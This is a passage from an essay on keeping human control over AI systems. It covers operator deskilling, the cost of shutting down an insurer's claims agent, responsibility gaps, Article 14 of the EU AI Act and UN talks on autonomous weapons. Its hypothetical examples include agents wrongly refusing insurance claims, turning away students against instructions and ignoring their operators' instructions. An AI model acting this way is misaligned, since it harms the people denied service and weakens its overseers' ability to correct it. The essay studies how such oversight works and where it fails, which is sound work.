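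However, the pilots had never acquired much of this skill in the first place. The BEA also criticises the displays, the exercises and the cooperation between the copilots, so more manual flying might not have been enough. One accident also cannot show how often takeovers fail. In earlier cases where crews lost their speed readings, the aircraft stayed close to their flight paths, even though crews repeatedly failed to apply the correct procedure.

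### Detecting growths without AI

Researchers have looked for lost skill more directly in colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI can mark possible growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the system was on. The researchers compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without AI in the three months after.

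The share of colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% interval for the drop, 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

The patients also differed between the two periods. The later ones were slightly younger, which should reduce the number of adenomas, but more of them were men, which should increase it. The decline remained after adjustment for age and sex. But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, and the centres had no record of why more than a third of the patients were examined. Something else could have changed between autumn and winter. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned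 against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline. Advanced adenomas matter most, and the number found per examination hardly changed, although they were rare.

In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may have shifted their attention to other parts of the job, and that this is harmful only if nobody preserves the skills needed when the AI is absent or wrong. In a reply printed with the letter, Budzyń and two colleagues call their own work "hypothesis-generating".

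The main challenge came from a Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), which followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases. The table gives the share of examinations in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
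|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they used it. Neither group did significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. Six of the 13 doctors ended with a lower rate, five with a higher one and two with about the same.

The two studies may both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any decline may be temporary. They also cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved over less of the image when they used AI. A doctor who has become used to waiting for the AI's marks might lose that habit soon after the marks disappear.

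The Norwegian trial doesn't rule out a lasting loss, however. For experienced doctors, its 95% interval includes both a fall to about 23% and a rise to about 31%. Some of the less experienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase, and their growing experience could have hidden a loss. The doctors also estimated the size of growths by eye. A Japanese study that Pedersen and colleagues discuss found no decline in unaided detection over three years, but it also can't easily separate the effect of AI from that of experience.

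In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) treats the Polish result as an early signal that does not establish how large or lasting the effect is. That seems right, and the Norwegian trial, which is not among the review's nine main studies, is another reason for caution.

Even a temporary decline matters if an operator has to take over before recovering. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, distinguish attention, which people can recover within a session, from skill, which takes weeks or years to build or lose. People relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, but a sudden takeover does not give them time to do so. The paper presents a theory without new data, but the theory explains why an alarm that restores an operator's attention may not be enough to prepare them to take over.

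### A stop that nobody can afford

A skilled person with a working stop button may still be unable to use it if too few people remain to do the system's work. An insurer's software agent, for example, might handle 2,000 claims a day. In the first year, the company still has 50 people who can each settle 20 claims a day by hand, but by the fourth year only five are left. The director then suspects that the agent is wrongly refusing claims and considers turning it off for five days for an investigation. Of the 10,000 claims that will arrive in that time, the staff could have settled 5,000 in the first year but can now settle only 500.

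The higher cost changes how sure the director has to be. Let p be the probability that the agent is faulty, H the harm that a faulty agent would do if it kept running, and C the cost of stopping it. Stopping makes sense if

pH > C.

If H is €1 million and stopping costs €200,000, as in the first year, the director should act once the probability of a fault exceeds 20%. If stopping costs €800,000, as in the fourth year, the probability has to exceed 80%. The investigation that would raise the director's confidence may require turning the agent off. In the fourth year, the agent will therefore keep running after warnings that would have led the director to stop it in the first, even though the director's permissions are the same and an analysis of who can make or block a payment would give the same answer in both years.

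Someone with a decision-point account could say that the director still makes the decision, just under worse conditions. This is true, but it doesn't help customers whose claims the agent refuses in the meantime. The loss is easier to describe on a sustained-control account, because the system has become less responsive to people's reasons for stopping it.

Dependence does not always have this effect. A hospital depends on electricity but keeps generators. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues similarly that a society that hands over decisions does not necessarily lose human influence permanently, because people may keep effective decision rights, ways to replace the system and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The insurer has kept the right to decide but has lost most of its means of replacing the agent. It may have lost them gradually, through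 staff cuts that each looked sensible because the agent was working well.

### Practising for a takeover

The most direct remedy is regular manual work. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. Some would welcome this, since managers at one automated plant Bainbridge knew of had to be present at night to keep the operators from switching to manual control. For colonoscopy, van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled practice with the AI off, in routine work or in simulation.

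The Polish study suggests that this may not be enough. The doctors still did 648 of 1,382 examinations (47%) without AI after it was introduced, so if AI caused the decline, it did so despite a great deal of unaided practice. The doctors may also have needed feedback. Van de Sande and colleagues also want hospitals to measure performance with and without AI separately, because good results with AI could hide a decline in the doctors' own skill.

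Patients can also be worse off when doctors work without AI. Budzyń and colleagues cite a summary of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. On that estimate, a clinic that turns off the AI for 100 patients will find adenomas in about eight fewer of them. The difference may be much smaller for experienced doctors, who showed no measurable improvement with AI in the Norwegian trial.

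Where manual work is too dangerous or too rare, people can rehearse. The pilots of Air France 447 had practised handling a loss of speed readings in a simulator a few months before the accident. But they knew what was coming, and the simulator did not produce the many messages that confused them in the real event. Their stall exercises had taken place at low altitude, where they expected the warning. A completed exercise is therefore weak evidence that people are ready. Trainers cannot simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies for unfamiliar problems instead of fixed responses. But fast reactions require frequent practice on a realistic and expensive simulator.

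The insurer could rehearse a shutdown by turning off the agent without warning one morning and measuring how long its last action takes to finish and how many claims the staff can settle. This would test the last two steps of an intervention, which are easy to take for granted, and might reveal that nobody remembers how to issue a payment by hand. But each rehearsal delays real claims and can cause mistakes. The case for rehearsing shutdowns of AI agents also rests mostly on reasoning like this, because direct evidence that rehearsals improve real shutdowns is lacking.

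Reversible actions give people more time to notice mistakes. Some of the commands in Yue's screenshot moved emails to the trash. If a mailbox keeps its trash for 30 days, the owner has 30 days instead of three minutes. Zhong and colleagues' holding area for file changes has the same advantage. But keeping an action reversible causes delay, because a supplier, for example, cannot spend a payment that the buyer may still take back. And no one can reverse the disclosure of a secret or the use of force.

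Finally, an organisation can keep people who are able to do the work. Keeping all 50 at €50,000 each would cost the insurer €2.5 million a year for staff it rarely needed, and they would lose their skills if they had nothing to do. It would be cheaper to give the five remaining people 100 real claims a day, or 5% of the total, and decide in advance which claims they would handle first in a shutdown. They could then handle urgent claims, such as a flooded house, but not every claim for a broken phone. The director could also compare their decisions with the agent's, which would make it easier to notice that the agent was refusing too many claims.

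None of this helps when a fault develops within seconds and without warning. Bainbridge held that designers must then provide a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If they can't, and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, they should not build the system.

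## Who answers for harm that no single decision caused

Suppose the recall comes too late, and the harbour boats fire on the small vessel and kill a fisherman whose radio was broken. His family wants to know who is responsible. If the boats had called the relief officer first, and the officer had looked at the vessel and approved force, the family would have someone to ask. The officer would have known about the vessel, could have refused, and could explain the decision.

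Without such a decision, everyone involved has a reasonable defence. The engineers built boats that recognise vessels in general. The duty officer approved a patrol and went home at 16:00. The relief officer had a button but had not been briefed. Each contributed to the death, but none decided that this man should be shot. This is the strongest argument for decision points. It also supports the charge that sustained control spreads control over so many people that no one bears a meaningful share of the responsibility.

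### The responsibility gap

Philosophers usually hold someone responsible for a harm only if that person had some control over it and could have known it might happen. A machine that acts by itself can cause harm that nobody controlled or foresaw. Many writers call this a "responsibility gap", because it seems that someone should be responsible, but nobody is. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that the law cannot always close the gap by declaring someone responsible. Civil liability may require little more than having caused the harm, but criminal guilt usually requires much more. A government that declared commanders guilty of whatever their weapons did would treat them unfairly and might lose in court.

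A gap in responsibility arises only when everyone took reasonable care. If the duty officer knew that the fishing fleet would return after dark and activated a twelve-hour patrol anyway, the officer was careless, and ordinary blame applies. Even with a decision point, there may be nobody to blame, because an officer who approves force after an honest and reasonable mistake is not at fault. But that officer can at least explain why the boats fired on this vessel, which nobody else in the chain can do.

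Decision points help less with harm that builds up over many decisions. If the head of the research group had personally approved each of her agent's refusals to students, she would still be responsible for leaving the students without supervision. She would be responsible because she failed to notice the pattern, rather than because of any refusal she approved.

### Tracing when the people change

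Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven intend their tracing condition to prevent gaps in responsibility. It requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be able to understand it and to see that others may rightly hold them to account for its effects.

Responsibility for harm can trace back to an earlier decision. Drivers who are too drunk to steer have no control at the moment of the crash, but they are responsible because they chose to drink when they knew they would be driving. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea to cases involving several people and machines. For example, pilots normally defer to an automatic system that steers aircraft away from each other. A pilot who finds in an emergency that the system prevents the right manoeuvre may be responsible for not having checked it beforehand. But pilots rely on engineers and inspectors for such checks, and if the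 engineers or inspectors failed, responsibility traces back to them. Designers therefore have a duty to give users a system they can check.

The same person has to both understand the system and accept responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a weapon whose programmers know its limits but consider its use the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. This leaves a responsibility gap because no one meets both requirements. Meeting both matters even before an accident, because someone who understands a system and expects to answer for it has both the ability and a motive to prevent harm.

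A long operation makes the condition harder to meet. Suppose the navy runs the harbour patrol for three years. Ruth, the officer who sets it up, spends months with the boats and learns that at dusk they mistake low wooden hulls for debris. She expects to answer for whatever they do. In the second year, the supplier updates the software. The boats now recognise wooden hulls, but they treat any vessel that doesn't answer its radio as a threat. In the third year, after Ruth has left the navy and Tom has taken over her job and her instructions, the boats kill the fisherman.

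Ruth understood the patrol and accepted responsibility for it, but the system she understood no longer exists. The supplier's engineer understands the new software but has never considered who might die in the harbour. Tom knows he will be held responsible, but he believes the boats work as Ruth's notes describe. Ruth might still satisfy the tracing condition if it is taken literally, because it includes people from the system's past. That reading would make tracing worthless here, since Ruth could do nothing to prevent the death.

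A lot then depends on whether Tom could have understood the boats. If the supplier sent him a clear account of the update and he didn't read it, responsibility traces back to his taking command without checking, as with the pilot. If nobody sent one, responsibility traces back to whoever installed the update without telling the harbour, or whoever let Ruth leave without a proper handover. But if each handover lost only a little knowledge, and each loss was reasonable, responsibility may not trace back to anyone.

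Keeping Ruth would not have been enough. Schwarz (2021), in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, notes that AI systems need frequent updates, which can prevent operators from ever forming the accurate picture they need when the system fails. So in a long operation, somebody has to check the tracing condition again after each change of staff or software, and suspend the patrol until a named person meets it. A decision point would make responsibility depend less on the navy's institutional memory, but only if Tom can see the vessel for himself. If his screen shows only the word "hostile", his decision also depends on the updated software.

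### Answering without blame

Tracing requires finding someone who understood the system. In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener (2024) proposes a less demanding kind of responsibility, starting from the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who kills a child despite taking every care. Although the driver is not to blame, most people would be appalled if he told the parents that it was bad luck and had nothing to do with him. The parents are entitled to hear from him what happened and what care he took.

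Kiener calls this "strict moral answerability". People are answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind. "Strict" means they need not have done anything wrong. Under strict liability in law, a person may have to pay or face punishment however careful they were. An answerable person who took proper care owes an explanation but is not to blame.

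The argument builds on the legal philosopher John Gardner's view that a reason does not disappear when someone fails to act on it. A parent who had good reason to take the children to the beach today, but didn't, has a reason to take them tomorrow or at least to apologise. Similarly, the driver is still bound by his duty to protect pedestrians after the accident, and answering to the parents is part of the next best thing he can do. Kiener presents this as the best explanation of such cases, not as a proof.

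David Shoemaker, another philosopher, holds that people answer for their judgement. The driver's judgement was sound, so on this view he has nothing to answer for. Shoemaker adds that people can answer for a harm only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against causing it, and nobody has that opportunity when the harm is unforeseeable. Kiener replies that the opportunity came earlier. The driver could not respond to the danger to this child, but he could respond to the danger to pedestrians in general by checking his brakes and driving carefully. (Kiener's *Strict Moral Answerability* (2024) also takes up the objection that the whole idea is a contradiction in terms.)

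Critics may feel that this changes the subject, because they were looking for somebody to blame. Kiener answers that having nobody to blame leaves a gap only if blame is needed, and that a fair practice of answering for harm might remove that need. People could still be blamed if their answers revealed a fault. The argument is less convincing for killings in war, where relatives often want more than an explanation, although punishing someone would still be unjust if everyone involved had taken care.

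### Overseeing in advance as a duty

Baum and colleagues, who include Kiener, apply strict answerability to people who direct an agent through standing instructions. Their argument has three steps:

1. Roles bring duties to guard against certain harms. A driver must guard against collisions, and a supervisor must guard against neglecting students.
2. Standing instructions express the reasons that come with a role, such as the supervisor's duties to her students.
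3. When someone uses an agent, guarding against these harms consists in writing the instructions, checking the agent's record against them and revising them.

They conclude that overseeing the agent in advance is how the head of the group carries out her duty. If a student goes without supervision, the head's responsibility depends on whether her instructions protected what her role required and whether she checked and revised them as carefully as the risks demanded, not on whether she foresaw that particular refusal.

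The third step is the most doubtful. She could also give students a phone number to call when the agent turns them away, or handle their requests herself. Baum and colleagues already count the decision whether to use an agent as part of oversight, and they could count the phone number too. But the more "oversight" covers, the closer the step comes to the tautology that she does her duty by doing whatever her duty requires. The step still has one practical consequence, that perfunctory oversight does not fulfill her duty.

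A student who has missed supervision can demand an answer even if nobody can reconstruct how the agent reached its decisions. The head of the group might justify the refusals, for instance by showing that an urgent deadline came first. She might offer an excuse, admitting that the instructions were poor but explaining why she could not have known. She might also argue that the harm lay outside her role, or that the agent did not cause it. If none of this is true, she should apologise, and she may deserve blame.

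Baum and colleagues also say who is responsible for each point where the loop of writing, running, inspecting and revising can break. The examples in the table are invented.

| Failure in | Example | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Specifying | The head of the group never mentions that students need supervision. | The head |
| Translating | She mentions it, but the software reduces her reasons to "earliest request wins". | The provider |
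| Complying | The instruction reaches the agent intact, but the agent turns students away regardless. | The provider |
| Inspecting | The record shows 14 refusals to students, and she doesn't read it. | The head (or the provider, if the record is unreadable) |

If none of these failures occurred and a student still went without supervision, the head of the group must answer for it but is not to blame. She may also have to answer when the provider is at fault, and then both are fully answerable. Failures in translating and complying are hard to tell apart from outside, because the student gets the same refusal in either case and only the provider can examine the software. The classification would be much more useful if providers had to open their records after a harm.

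It also assumes one person in charge. Baum and colleagues leave aside cases where several people share oversight or the overseer is an institution, so they do not cover the harbour. Kiener's conditions do cover it. Ruth wrote the instructions, Tom kept them in force and the engineer changed the software, and each had a duty to guard against shooting fishermen. Tom may not know why Ruth chose her rules, but the family can fairly ask why he kept them. Strict answerability therefore works better than tracing when staff change, because it does not require anyone to have understood the boats. However, the answers may be thin, and "I followed the file" would not satisfy many families.

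### Luck and the number of people to ask

Whether someone has a harm to answer for depends partly on luck. In one of Kiener's examples, Dan operates a driverless car, and a glitch in his settings makes it speed up. If the glitch hadn't done so, a fault in Carol's back-up software would have. Only Dan has to answer for the harm, because the fault in Carol's software never took effect.

Baum and colleagues accept that anyone who takes on a role takes on some luck with it, but they argue that bad luck does not make adequate instructions negligent, since the head of the group can still justify or excuse what she wrote. This seems fair, provided other people distinguish having to answer for harm from being to blame for it. Having a person approve each action would not remove luck either. If ten officers each approve force against a different vessel on the same evidence, and one vessel turns out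 to be a fishing boat, only the officer who approved force against that boat has a fisherman's death to answer for.

Kiener thinks that harm from AI usually leaves too many answerable people rather than too few. In a variation on the example, Carol's software mistakes a gap in the fog for clear weather and accelerates, while Dan's fuel-efficient tyres lose their grip. The car crashes only because both happen. On Kiener's view, each of them is answerable for the whole crash. Sharing responsibility with more people does not make anyone less responsible, because another person's part in a death does not excuse one's own.

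In principle, this answers the charge that sustained control dilutes responsibility. In practice, programmers who expect commanders to be careful may be less careful. Kiener also acknowledges a dilemma: victims cannot question every engineer, tester, regulator and manager, but picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. Someone could resolve this by voluntarily taking responsibility, which gives others permission to hold that person answerable. The navy could ask each officer who takes over the patrol to agree to be the first to answer for any harm. That would be fair only if the officer could also restrict the patrol and demand information from the supplier, rather than just take the blame.

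### Blame for the nearest operator

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that the operators of automated systems can end up protecting the technology by absorbing the blame for a failure. The title refers to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

In March 1979, part of the reactor core melted at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open and cooling water was draining away. Misleading information in the control room led the operators to think there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. Yet the plant's managers had ignored recurring problems with the filters, and other people had designed the control room.

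Certification can have the same effect. Under the standards Elish describes, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. After a crash like Air France 447, the pilots are therefore the only part of the system that can officially have failed.

A 2018 case is less clear. A self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona after its software failed to recognise her as one. The car's own safety features would probably have braked in time, but they were off in autonomous mode. The local police chief soon said that Uber was probably not at fault, but did not rule out charges against the safety driver. The driver had been looking down, possibly at a phone, and may have deserved some blame. But the driver's job was to watch a car that drove itself and take over in an emergency, and people are bad at this.

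Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the operators could not see the malfunction, and that investigators had spent months looking for the cause before the story became public. This suggests that it helps to investigate before blaming anyone. Elish's cases are a few famous accidents, so they don't show how common misplaced blame is.

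The objection is most damaging to decision-point accounts. Someone who approves every action is the nearest operator by design, and their recorded approval makes them easy to blame even if they had ten seconds to decide and a misleading screen. Strict answerability has a similar weakness, because a company whose agent ignored instructions could shift blame to the user who agreed to answer for the agent. Baum and colleagues can reply that the company is fully answerable too, and that being answerable differs from being to blame. But newspapers may ignore that distinction, and Baum and colleagues do not settle who should pay compensation.

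### The capacity to judge

Schwarz doubts that people who work with AI weapons can remain capable of moral judgement, even when a person still makes the final choice. The US Army, for example, wants its ATLAS system to help ground vehicle crews find, identify and engage targets three times as fast by offering a list of objects to choose from. Schwarz argues that people tend to trust a computer's suggestions, cannot see how it reached them, and have too little time to think. Killing may become a choice between recommendations, and people who no longer have to judge whether to kill may lose the ability to make that judgement.

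Schwarz cites research on how people defer to computers but no measurements of moral judgement over time, so the loss of that judgement is a prediction. A defender of sustained control could add that writing standing instructions exercises moral judgement more than approving targets does. The head of the research group has to work out what she owes her students, and she finds cases in her agent's record that she had not considered. That is plausible for a research group but less so for a weapon, since a person writing rules at a desk never faces the people those rules may kill. Relying on decision points does not avoid the problem, because a gunner choosing from a list is already at one. If Schwarz is right, there will still be people to answer for harm under both accounts, but their answers will get worse.

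### A decision about this person

According to the objection from dignity, letting a machine kill someone wrongs that person even if the attack is lawful and accurate and somebody answers for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven list this objection separately from the responsibility gap and name the Holy See among its supporters. *Machines should not make life and death decisions*, a December 2026 post on the ICRC's blog, called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

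One version, close to Sparrow's argument about disrespect, is that someone must consider each particular person before killing them. Standing instructions cannot meet this requirement, however carefully people write and revise them, because they apply to kinds of people and situations. But soldiers who shell a trench do not consider the people in it one by one. Anyone who holds this version must either condemn much ordinary warfare or require only a human decision on each attack. The weaker requirement is more plausible, but it no longer concerns the particular person.

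Another version concerns mercy. Schwarz cites the philosopher Alexander Leveringhaus, who points out that people can pity an enemy. A soldier may therefore hold fire when the rules would allow a shot. Someone can instruct the boats to spare anyone who surrenders, but instructions cover only the cases that somebody thought of. The victim loses the chance that a person will see them and decide not to fire.

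Sustained control, however extensive, cannot answer either version of the objection unless it includes a decision point, such as an instruction never to fire on people until a human has looked at them and approved. A sustained-control account can accept that instruction, but then the human decision, rather than the sustained control, would answer the objection, and only if the person really looks. An officer who clears forty targets an hour from a list is hardly considering anyone. Those who agree with Burri that a machine shows no more disrespect than a lion will not think the objection needs an answer.

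### What the family could learn

Suppose the fisherman's family gets a hearing. On a decision-point account, those holding it would look for the person who approved force against this vessel. If Tom approved it after looking at the vessel, he can tell the family why. If nobody did, there is still a failure on this account, because the navy let its boats kill without anyone deciding that they should. The account is less helpful for explaining why Tom's screen was misleading, or for addressing harms like the neglect of the students, which might have happened even if someone had approved every step.

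On a sustained-control account, the hearing would call Ruth, Tom, the engineer and whoever neglected the handover. It could establish why the boats treated a silent radio as a threat, who should have noticed, and what has to change before the boats go out again. The family would probably learn more this way, but they would have to be told that nobody decided he should die.

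## What laws and military rules require

The fisherman's family could also ask whether the navy broke a rule on human control. The European Union's AI Act has detailed rules on oversight, but it excludes systems that serve only military purposes. That leaves the law of war, the navy's own regulations and any agreement that comes out of the UN talks in Geneva. The December 2025 UN draft, the US directive on autonomous weapons and the AI Act all mainly set conditions for the period in which a system operates. The draft and the directive don't require a human decision on every attack, and the AI Act requires a human decision in each case for only one type of system.

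### Article 14 of the AI Act

The Act's oversight duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. Some of these are products that already need an outside safety check, such as medical software that marks growths during a colonoscopy. Others are on a list of sensitive uses, such as sorting job applications and assessing creditworthiness. The list includes pricing life and health insurance but not settling property claims or managing a professor's calendar, so the insurer's agent and the secretary agent would probably fall outside these duties.

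Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems, to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively "during the period in which they are in use". This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, its autonomy and its setting. The provider can build the oversight measures into the system or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

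The fourth paragraph lists what overseers must be able to do, as far as is "appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor its operation for "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance";
- (b) remain aware that people tend to rely too much on a system's output;
- (c) interpret the output correctly;
- (d) decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
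- (e) intervene in its operation, or halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar.

Clauses (a) and (e) are about sustained operation. Clause (d) creates an optional decision point, because the overseer may override an output but does not have to approve it before it takes effect. Clause (b) looks the weakest, since Mackworth's observers did no better when he urged them to be attentive. The whole list describes what the provider has to make possible, so a system could meet it even if nobody was watching.

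The fifth paragraph contains the Act's one compulsory decision point. If a system identifies people at a distance, for example from a camera in a station, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. However, EU or national law can waive this check as disproportionate for police, migration, border and asylum authorities, which are among the most likely users.

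### Outputs and actions

Three of the five clauses refer to the system's "output". The Act's definition of an AI system lists "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" as examples of outputs. This wording works well for software that advises people. If a program scores a job applicant 40 out of 100, a recruiter can look at the application and disregard the score.

It works less well for an agent that advertises the job, answers questions, rejects applicants and books interviews, all overnight. A rejection email is also an output, but by the time the recruiter reads it, the applicant has too. The recruiter can then reverse the rejection only if the applicant is still interested. Clause (d) would have its full effect only if the agent waited before sending, and the Act has no general rule requiring that. Clause (e) is similarly hard to apply, because if somebody stops the agent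 after it has offered one job to two people, it is not obvious what a safe state would be.

The agent might also turn away most people who have taken time off to raise children. An overseer would have no single output to override, just as the head of the research group could not tell from any single refusal that her students were going without supervision. Clause (a) is more useful here because it refers to the system's operation, which can include a series of actions. An overseer could reasonably call the pattern "unexpected performance", but somebody has to find it first, and the agent may have followed its instructions perfectly.

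### Duties on deployers and after sale

Other articles fill some of these gaps. Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority", and support them. Deployers must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and keep any logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk, they must suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities. The duty to suspend use has no exception for organisations that have let go of the staff who used to do the work the system now does.

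Article 72 also requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, to check whether it still complies with the Act. Where relevant, they must analyse how it interacts with other AI systems. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. For systems that keep learning, the Act exempts changes that the provider specified in the original assessment. This exemption resembles Zhang and Zhang's list of changes that leave a permission in force.

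These duties come closer to sustained control than Article 14 does by itself, but the Act doesn't specify how many decisions one person can oversee or how an employer should check whether its overseers still notice mistakes. Six months of logs may also be too little to find a pattern in hiring for a job that a company fills once a year.

The EU AI Act's duties on high-risk systems don't apply yet. They were originally due to start in August 2026 and August 2027, but an amendment in force since July 2026 moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until then, a company that wants Article 14's protections has to adopt them voluntarily.

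### The UN draft on autonomous weapons

At a UN consultation in 2025, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, asked states whether the law of war always requires direct human control or oversight while a weapon selects and engages a target. The alternative, Reaching Critical Will reported, was that people could sometimes exercise control beforehand.

The 18 December 2025 draft of GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the working document of the expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, leans towards the second answer. It bans using these weapons if people cannot anticipate and limit their effects as the law of war requires, but it doesn't ban them for choosing their own targets. An earlier version, from November 2024, banned weapons that operate without "context-appropriate" human control and judgement, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The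 December 2025 draft instead calls such control "needed" and lists measures through which states "should" ensure it.

Most of these measures concern the operation as a whole. States should limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements a weapon can undertake by itself. They should keep the weapon within a defined perimeter and restrict it to military objects. It should not be able to change its mission significantly without human involvement, for instance by learning during use.

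The draft gives no figures for any of these limits, and the limit on the number of engagements matters a lot. If a navy set it at one, it would need a new human decision before each further attack, which is close to what Article 36 asked for in 2013. With a limit of 50, the navy could activate the weapon once and let it carry out up to 50 attacks without another human decision.

Under the provision on stopping a weapon, states should make sure that people can deactivate it in time "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. Either is enough, so a weapon that shuts itself down after six hours would comply even if nobody could recall it before then.

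Only one measure mainly concerns the decision to attack. It calls for a responsible chain of command in which a human assesses the legal obligations, particularly regarding the effects of the weapon's identification, selection and engagement functions. The draft does not specify when this person must make the assessment or whether each target needs a new one, so the duty officer could arguably have made it at 08:00.

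The International Committee of the Red Cross, in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), asked states to limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Unlike a civilian bus that has temporarily carried soldiers, these targets are unlikely to be protected from attack by the time a weapon strikes, so the restriction would partly address the problem of stale approval. Earlier drafts contained such a restriction, but it was missing from the July 2026 version.

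The organisation also proposed a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It struggles to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk to civilians and to wounded or surrendering soldiers. The proposal goes further than requiring limits on an operation or a human decision beforehand, because under this ban no form of control would make these weapons acceptable.

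### Changes in September 2026

The expert group met for the last time under its mandate from 31 August to 4 September. On 3 September, the chair circulated a revised draft without an earlier paragraph on making and acquiring unlawful weapons. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the session, the chair explains that the paragraph was removed because some delegations thought "shall" sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. Switzerland warned that any further deletion could endanger the whole package.

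More deletions followed on the last day. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post investigation, reports that the United States and Russia forced the removal of a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the same investigation by a Xinhua reporter, adds that the review was to happen before a strike. The two countries also had the group delete requirements that weapons work predictably and reliably, and that users consider ethics. The meeting was closed to observers, and each country brought about ten lawyers, who made changes faster than small delegations could follow.

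Xinhua, China's state news agency, has an interest in passing on criticism of the United States, but Austria publicly made a similar complaint. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, records Austria's delegate regretting that a few delegations had introduced far-reaching changes at the last minute.

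The deletions affected both kinds of control. A review of each target before a strike would have been the closest thing in the text to a required decision point. Predictability matters more for sustained control, because a commander who cannot predict what a weapon will do gains little from choosing where and for how long it operates. The ICRC had called the requirements on testing, predictability and reliability essential to making human control meaningful. Neither news report mentions that the limits on duration and area were deleted, but neither is presented as a complete list of changes.

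The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. According to the chair, the report still requires control and human judgement and specifies how people should exercise them. Shortly before the adoption, the chair explained that the report's description of autonomous weapons excludes systems used against a "specific group of targets" that the attackers have chosen themselves, such as a particular formation. A weapon that receives only a category of target and selects the objects itself is still covered. Amoroso and Tamburrini's example of missiles fired at a line of tanks illustrates a similar distinction. The United Nations transcript of the chair's explanation also records Türkiye's view that the report does not demand "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use.

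Russia told the preparatory meeting that human control was important but that each state should choose its form. Under that approach, a state could accept the report and change very little. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch regretted that the report did not reflect all the progress the group had made, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

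### The Review Conference of November 2026

The states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons did not agree to start those negotiations at their Review Conference in November. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that they instead gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to work out an international instrument. They will decide only after the drafting whether it should be binding. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so opposition from a few, including the United States and Russia, was enough to prevent a treaty mandate. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

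*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how, during the last night of the talks, a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol became one for an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about 2:00 a.m., the draft still called for states to negotiate an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected both to negotiating and to including prohibitions and restrictions. By 3:30, "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. Løvold supports a treaty and concludes that states that want one will have to pursue it elsewhere.

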